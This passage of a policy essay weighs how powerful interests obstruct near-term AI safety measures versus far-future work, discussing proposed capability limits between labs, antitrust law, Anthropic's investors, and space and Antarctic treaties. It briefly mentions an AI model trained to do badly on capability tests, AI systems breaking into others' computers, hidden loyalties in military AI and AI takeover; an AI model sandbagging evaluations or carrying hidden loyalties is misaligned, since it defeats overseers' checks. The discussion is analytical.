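OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7, which is equivalent to choosing between 2.7 equally likely fragments. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Because this small drop separates an early chatbot from a system that can do original mathematics, a limit would have to be precise.

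Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published Anthropic's losses and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity would be a poor limit. Each company measures it on different code, so their results aren't comparable. It also describes a model before reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal of ability. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives Kaplan's example: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Kaplan warned that if companies agreed to limit only the earlier stage of training, they would do more reinforcement learning instead, which might be more dangerous.

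Outside evaluators could solve the first problem by testing every model on the same secret text. They would have to measure the loss per character, because companies divide text into fragments differently. The second problem is harder because solving it requires measuring what a finished model can do, and a company might train a model to do badly on the test. Kaplan's post suggests placing outside evaluators inside companies. Neither OpenAI's proposal nor Pachocki's earlier essay names anyone to check that companies comply.

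Altman and Brockman also didn't say what should happen to a company that crosses the first limit, or where that limit should be, beyond suggesting that it depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short comment on their proposal, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because Pachocki published measurements that a real agreement could use, and Kaplan's objections show that a competitor took the details seriously. But until the companies set a numerical limit and choose who will check it, accepting the proposal doesn't commit them to anything. Brockman's record is mixed, since he helped fund a campaign for light regulation.

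### Antitrust law

An agreement to slow down might also be illegal. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

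US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and customers who prove that such an agreement harmed them can recover three times their losses. The subscribers will probably struggle to prove there was an agreement. Several executives can say that a slowdown would be wise without having promised each other anything, and the Supreme Court has held that similar behaviour alone doesn't prove an agreement. Agreeing to cap capability would be much riskier for the companies. In 1978 the court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding among engineers. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous.

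Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety without legal risk. Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. Both positions make sense if they refer to different kinds of cooperation. Companies can probably share a method for detecting deception, or warn each other about an accident, with little legal risk. An agreement not to train models beyond a certain level would restrict what they sell and could save them billions of dollars in computing costs while customers paid the same prices. Antitrust law exists to prevent this sort of agreement, so a company might seek a waiver for either safety or profit.

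In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance would give companies only partial protection, because a regulator's promise not to sue doesn't stop customers from suing. An act of Congress could protect the companies fully. Congress could also impose the limit itself, so that the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything.

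Antitrust law allows a company to pause its training whenever it likes, as OpenAI did a week after the subscribers filed their suit, so the law doesn't explain why companies won't stop on their own. It mainly hinders the type of restraint that companies say they prefer, in which everyone slows down together.

### Investors' expectations

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At the end of the first day of trading, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion.

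Shareholders who want a return of 10 per cent a year need Anthropic's value to rise by about $175 billion in the first year. If a pause stopped that growth for eleven days, it would cost them about $5 billion. A year's pause would cost them $175 billion, and probably more, because competitors would have time to take the company's customers.

The directors may still choose to pause. Anthropic's founders set it up as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. Investors also knew about the company's views on safety when they bought shares. But the law doesn't require the directors to pause, and a falling share price would make it harder to pay staff in shares and raise money for computing power. The employees who forced OpenAI's board to back down in 2023 had similar financial interests.

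Some shareholders might gain from an industry-wide slowdown. A pension fund that owns shares in Anthropic, Google and Microsoft has little stake in which of them wins, and a catastrophe would ruin all its investments. Such funds could press every company to accept the same limit, although coordinating competitors through their shareholders might create another antitrust problem.

Anthropic's share price fell below $83 within a week of the listing, and by 4 December it was about 45 per cent above that level, according to Fortune. These movements are little guide to how the market would react to a major pause, because the company hasn't announced one since the listing.

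### From weeks to years

OpenAI's two pauses are evidence that a leading AI company will sometimes stop valuable work for safety. OpenAI stopped while its competitors continued, and it kept some expensive safeguards afterwards. Outside pressure may have contributed, since politicians, experts and journalists were watching by September.

The pauses also protected OpenAI's business. A company whose systems break into other people's computers risks lawsuits, government action and lost customers. After the September accident, engineers could find the gap, close it and test the repair within days. But nobody knows how long it would take to make a superintelligent system reliably safe, so a company that paused until then would have no obvious restart date.

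The competitive harm from a delay can also rise suddenly when the delay outlasts a company's lead. A company with a three-month lead keeps most of it after a two-week pause, but is three months behind after a six-month pause. OpenAI's pauses lasted 25 days in total, even counting from the September accident. The common limit in Gan's illustrative model adds 51 months, about 60 times as long.

The hold that OpenAI placed on its largest training run in August was closer to that kind of restraint, because it depended on evidence about the models' behaviour and had no announced end date. Keeping such a hold in place after a rival had released a better model would be stronger evidence of restraint, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all given themselves permission to do less in that situation.

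## Which kind of work do powerful interests obstruct more?

Companies and governments have weakened many near-term measures on AI, but they may also obstruct far-future work. A donor who gives up on an AI safety law because the industry will dilute it, and funds a campaign on the ownership of space instead, will face different opponents. The change makes success more likely only if the new opponents are weaker, care less or haven't organised yet.

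### Acting before anyone has money at stake

Some far-future questions have few organised opponents today. No company earns anything from other star systems, and few businesses depend on a particular answer about the rights of digital minds. Governments might therefore be able to agree on rules now with little opposition. Those rules would then have the advantage of being existing policy. Baumgartner's team found this advantage in Washington, where opponents of a change can usually block it.

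Antarctica is the most encouraging precedent. Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. *The Antarctic Treaty* (2024), by ASOC, a coalition of conservation groups, explains that it took effect in 1961 and reserves the continent for peace and science. Seven of the twelve had claimed territory there, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The treaty left those claims as they were and barred new ones, so no government had to tell its voters that it had given up land.

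The treaty's members later negotiated over mining for six years, and in 1988 they finished an agreement that would have permitted it under careful regulation. The agreement needed the support of every country with a territorial claim, and Australia and France refused to bring it into force, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. They pushed for a ban instead and got one in the Madrid Protocol of 1991. The ban has no expiry date. The explanatory notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013* say that until 2048 every country with a vote under the treaty must agree to any change, and that the ban can't end unless binding rules on mining are in force.

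No company was mining Antarctica in 1991, so the mining ban didn't close a business. But fishing fleets already work in the surrounding ocean, and in October 2026 the commission that regulates them failed for the tenth year running to create a new marine protected area. *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026) reports growing pressure to expand the harvest. *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026) reports that many members had pressed for protection, but the commission works by consensus, so one country can block a new rule. The same requirement protects the mining ban, because one country can also block its repeal. It therefore matters a great deal whether a rule is adopted before the industry it restricts develops.

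But opponents can organise long before there is an industry. The UN adopted the Moon Agreement in December 1979, seven years after the last astronauts had left the Moon. It called the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind" and required countries to share the benefits equitably, but it didn't forbid mining. Multinational Monitor (1980) reported that the agreement's supporters replied that it only required governments to set up international rules once mining was about to become feasible.

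The main opponent of the Moon Treaty in the United States was the L-5 Society, whose 3,500 members hoped to see people living in space colonies. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Moon Treaty' seen bar to private role in space* describes how the Society lobbied the Senate while United Technologies, which made aircraft engines and helicopters, bought newspaper advertisements against "socializing the moon". The two ranking members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked the State Department to delay. President Carter ordered a review, according to Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm*, and the United States never signed. By 1982, insiders quoted in an article on the National Space Society's website considered the treaty "essentially dead".

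Fear of a precedent may explain some of this opposition. The L-5 Society's lobbyist, Leigh Ratiner, had represented Kennecott Copper, one of the companies that hoped to mine the deep seabed. Governments were then negotiating a Law of the Sea treaty with similar language about common heritage, so a seabed mining company had reason to care about rules for the Moon. Rights for digital minds could provoke the same reaction, even from an AI company with no interest in the year 2500, because a rule that lets a digital mind refuse work could apply to the company's next product. Idaho passed a law denying legal personhood to AI in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024.

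Ratiner also argued for waiting because the issue wasn't urgent. He told The Christian Science Monitor that "there is no race under way to grasp, exploit, or hold resources" in space, and asked why anyone was in a hurry. Campaigners for early agreements will often hear this reply, because senators have little reason to vote soon on an issue that doesn't yet threaten anyone's income.

### Rules that nobody defends

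An early agreement must also survive once people can make money by evading it. *Governing Outer Space* (Sandler, 2025) points out that only three countries had put satellites into orbit when governments wrote the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and its companion treaties. The 1967 treaty has survived, though governments now dispute the meaning of its most valuable clause, Article II, which declares that outer space is "not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty", or by use or occupation. No state has tried to annex the Moon, but the treaty doesn't define appropriation, so it leaves open whether a company may mine the Moon and sell what it finds.

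Several governments have since settled that question in favour of mining. A 2015 US law (GovInfo) entitles citizens to own and sell the resources they obtain from asteroids and elsewhere in space. Luxembourg passed its own law in 2017, and Finnigan (2023) also lists the United Arab Emirates and Japan. *Space Mining in Practice*, from the European Society of International Law, attributes such laws partly to investors, who want legal certainty before they commit large sums. The Artemis Accords, which are US-led, non-binding principles, also treat mining as compatible with the treaty. About 76 countries have signed them, according to Jardine's *Lunar Takes #2*.

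Other governments say these national laws violate Article II, according to the National Space Society's *NSS COPUOS 2025 Report* (2025). A UN working group is trying to draft principles that everyone can accept. In *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, Ünüvar (2026) sees agreement emerging on some wording in the working group's September draft. But the principles won't be binding, and the UN's legal subcommittee doesn't meet again until April 2027. Sandler proposes regular conferences at which the treaty's members could agree on definitions without ratifying a new treaty. That would bypass the US Senate, where opponents of the Moon Agreement concentrated their efforts, but the countries that have legalised mining would still have to consent.

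The Moon Agreement has done worse. It came into force in 1984 without the United States, the Soviet Union or China. Saudi Arabia joined in 2012, but its withdrawal took effect in January 2024 and left 17 parties, according to the United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*. Listner thinks the Saudi government wanted the freedom to profit from space resources and to compete with the United Arab Emirates (*Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia’s withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*). This is an inference, but the timing fits, since Saudi Arabia signed the Artemis Accords six months before it gave notice.

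The Antarctic mining ban had much better defenders. Greenpeace, WWF and other groups campaigned through the 1980s to make the continent a world park, according to Umweltbundesamt, the German environment agency, and two governments were willing to use their veto. Campaigners were still active at the protocol's 25th anniversary, when they welcomed the members' promise to keep the ban, Maritime Professional reported. Space has lacked a movement of that size. *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that researchers are now calling for a moratorium on industrial exploitation of the Moon. This resembles Forethought's proposal for a temporary ban on acquiring resources in space, but the call comes eleven years after the American law.

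Even the Antarctic mining ban hasn't faced its hardest test, because nobody has yet found a mineral there that would clearly repay the cost of digging through the ice. Its survival so far is also weak evidence that it will last. If governments had a 1 per cent chance of abandoning it each year, it would have had a 75 per cent chance of lasting from 1998, when it took effect, until 2026. If the yearly chance were 0.1 per cent, the figure would be 97 per cent, so 28 years of survival is only slight evidence for the lower rate. Yet at the higher rate the ban would almost certainly fail within a thousand years, while at the lower rate it would have a better than one in three chance of lasting that long.

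A rule for space might not need to last that long. If the original owners of star systems can keep them indefinitely, a fair rule only has to survive until the first settlers divide them up. Its defenders would have to keep winning for decades, perhaps a century, and they would face the greatest temptation at the end, when the resources came within reach.

The Antarctic ban's strength also shows a drawback of the reauthorisation clauses that Forethought recommends. If the mining ban had needed a unanimous vote to continue after 2048, a single country that wanted to mine could have ended it. The clause would let later governments correct a bad rule, but it would also let opponents of a good rule end it without having to repeal it. Drafters could reduce the problem by keeping the old rule in force until governments agreed on a replacement, which is close to what the Madrid Protocol does.

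### Who would lose from a better future

Campaigners against extinction can appeal to powerful people's desire to survive, while campaigners for a fairer future may have to ask them to give something up. In a written symposium during the EA Forum's 2025 debate week, Tyler John described trajectory changes as "longterm power grabs by people with a certain set of values". He called this view cynical and oversimplified, but said it was roughly his own. If it is right, much far-future work competes directly with people already trying to gain or keep power.

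The Moon Agreement supports this view. The Antarctic Treaty let governments keep their territorial claims and postpone the dispute over them, whereas the Moon Agreement would have required companies with the best technology to share the benefits. The prospect of redistribution was enough to make those companies oppose the agreement, even though nobody had yet made money from the Moon. MacAskill and Assadi's proposal to spread power over the institutions that govern AGI would require richer companies and stronger states to give up more.

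On the other hand, the rich might lose very little from sharing space. Forethought estimates that humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems. Divided equally among 8 billion people, that is more than a trillion each. A billionaire who accepted an equal share would still own far more than anyone ever has. But Forethought also notes that some people want to be richer than as many others as possible, and no amount of wealth can satisfy all of them. Governments have a similar problem, since a state that fears a rival wants more power than that rival.

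John's own remark includes a more hopeful argument. Most people care much less about distant rewards than immediate ones, so few are trying to control the long-term future. A trajectory change that shifts power only after today's leaders are gone might therefore meet little resistance, as might a treaty that takes effect in 2150.

The argument that distant rewards leave powerful interests indifferent is weakest for the far-future work that would matter most. Forethought responds to the concern that the effects of such work will wash out over time by arguing that AGI and space settlement may make some decisions permanent this century, possibly within a few decades. If that is correct, today's executives and presidents may live to enjoy whatever they secure, so they have strong reason to fight for it. If it is wrong, they have less reason to fight, but a reform made now will probably wash out.

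Powerful people might also take over far-future work instead of obstructing it. The American law of 2015 set a rule for space before anyone had mined an asteroid, as advocates of early agreement recommend, and it favours whoever can get there first. When there are no organised opponents, bad rules are easy to pass as well as good ones. Near-term work has a similar problem in regulatory capture, but people who disagree about nearly everything else, including what would count as a fair division of the galaxy, still agree that human extinction would be a failure.

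None of this shows that survival measures meet less opposition in practice. An AI company's owners may want to live and still resist a law that costs them $50 billion, especially if they doubt that their product is dangerous. Another participant in the symposium pointed out that promoting democracy might appeal to more people than reducing AI risk, even if "preventing extinction" sounds better than "trajectory change" in the abstract. A campaigner has to persuade people to accept a particular measure, and an appealing goal won't help much if the measure threatens their income.

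### Work that belongs to both kinds

Many measures fall on both sides of the comparison. MacAskill's list of ways to improve the future includes preventing autocracy after AGI and slowing an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Both could also reduce near-term existential risk, since such an autocracy might be permanent and a slower explosion might prevent an AI takeover.

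Suppose a law required inspectors to check that military AI systems have no hidden loyalty to one person, and required several officials to approve any change to the systems' instructions. The law might stop a president from seizing power permanently or, if no dictatorship was ever likely, leave power slightly more evenly spread for centuries. In either case, the developer would object to the inspections and the president would object to losing control. The Defense Department fought Anthropic for months over a milder restriction on how it could use AI, and it would have no reason to resist this law less if the law were classified as far-future work.

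AI companies hold some of this power themselves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that people are handing more and more decisions to AI systems with wide discretion, and that a handful of companies decide how the systems use it. Within those companies, only a few people are mainly responsible for a model's character. He sees shaping that character as a way to influence both the concentration of power in the near term and the values of superintelligence later. A model's character could be unusually easy to change, since doing so requires persuading a few employees rather than passing legislation. But an owner who wanted a more obedient model could overrule those employees just as easily.

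Work that serves both goals faces the same opponents whichever goal a campaigner has in mind. Each kind also includes work that hardly anyone opposes. A foundation can buy protective equipment to reduce near-term risk, or pay philosophers to study the governance of space to help shape the far future, and its main difficulty will be indifference. Opposition therefore seems to vary more within each kind of work than between the two.

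### Multiplying the chances

Opposition is only one of the things that can make a measure fail. The earlier definition of political feasibility combined two conditions, that those in power adopt a measure and that they keep to it. It helps to separate them here, because a near-term measure may have to last for decades and a far-future one for centuries:

chance of success = chance of adoption × chance that it works if adopted × chance that it lasts as long as needed

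The figures in this table are invented. The near-term measure could be a strict international limit on AI training, which powerful companies and states oppose. The far-future measure could be an early treaty on space, which they mostly ignore.

| Measure | Adopted | Works if adopted | Lasts as long as needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.012 |
| Far-future | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
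| Far-future, certain to be adopted | 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Far-future, with an early lock-in | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.040 |
| Far-future, with an early lock-in and stronger opposition | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.010 |

Governments are eight times as likely to adopt the far-future measure, but the near-term measure is three times as likely to succeed overall. The far-future measure would become the more likely to succeed only if opposition cut the near-term measure's chance of adoption to below about one in sixty. Even if removing all opposition made adoption of the far-future measure certain, its chance of success would be only 1 per cent, still lower than the near-term measure's.

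The order also reverses if the far-future measure is likely enough to last. With an early lock-in, its chance of success rises to 4 per cent, more than three times that of the near-term measure. The two measures break even when the far-future measure has a 15 per cent chance of lasting as long as needed. But if the prospect of lock-in draws the attention of powerful people, adoption becomes less likely. If the chance of adoption falls below 12 per cent, the near-term measure is ahead again.

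The three chances also affect one another. Campaigners can often get a measure adopted by removing what its opponents dislike most, as California's legislators did when they replaced SB 1047 with SB 53, but the weaker measure is less likely to work. Suppose a compromise raised the near-term measure's chance of adoption from 5 to 50 per cent but lowered its chance of working from 30 to 2 per cent. Its overall chance of success would fall from 1.2 to 0.8 per cent, even though adoption would be ten times as likely.

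These figures compare the chances of success, not the value of succeeding. In the first two rows, the far-future measure would still be the better choice if its success were worth more than three times as much as the near-term measure's. With an early lock-in and no extra opposition, the near-term measure would be better if its success were worth more than about 3.3 times as much as the far-future measure's.
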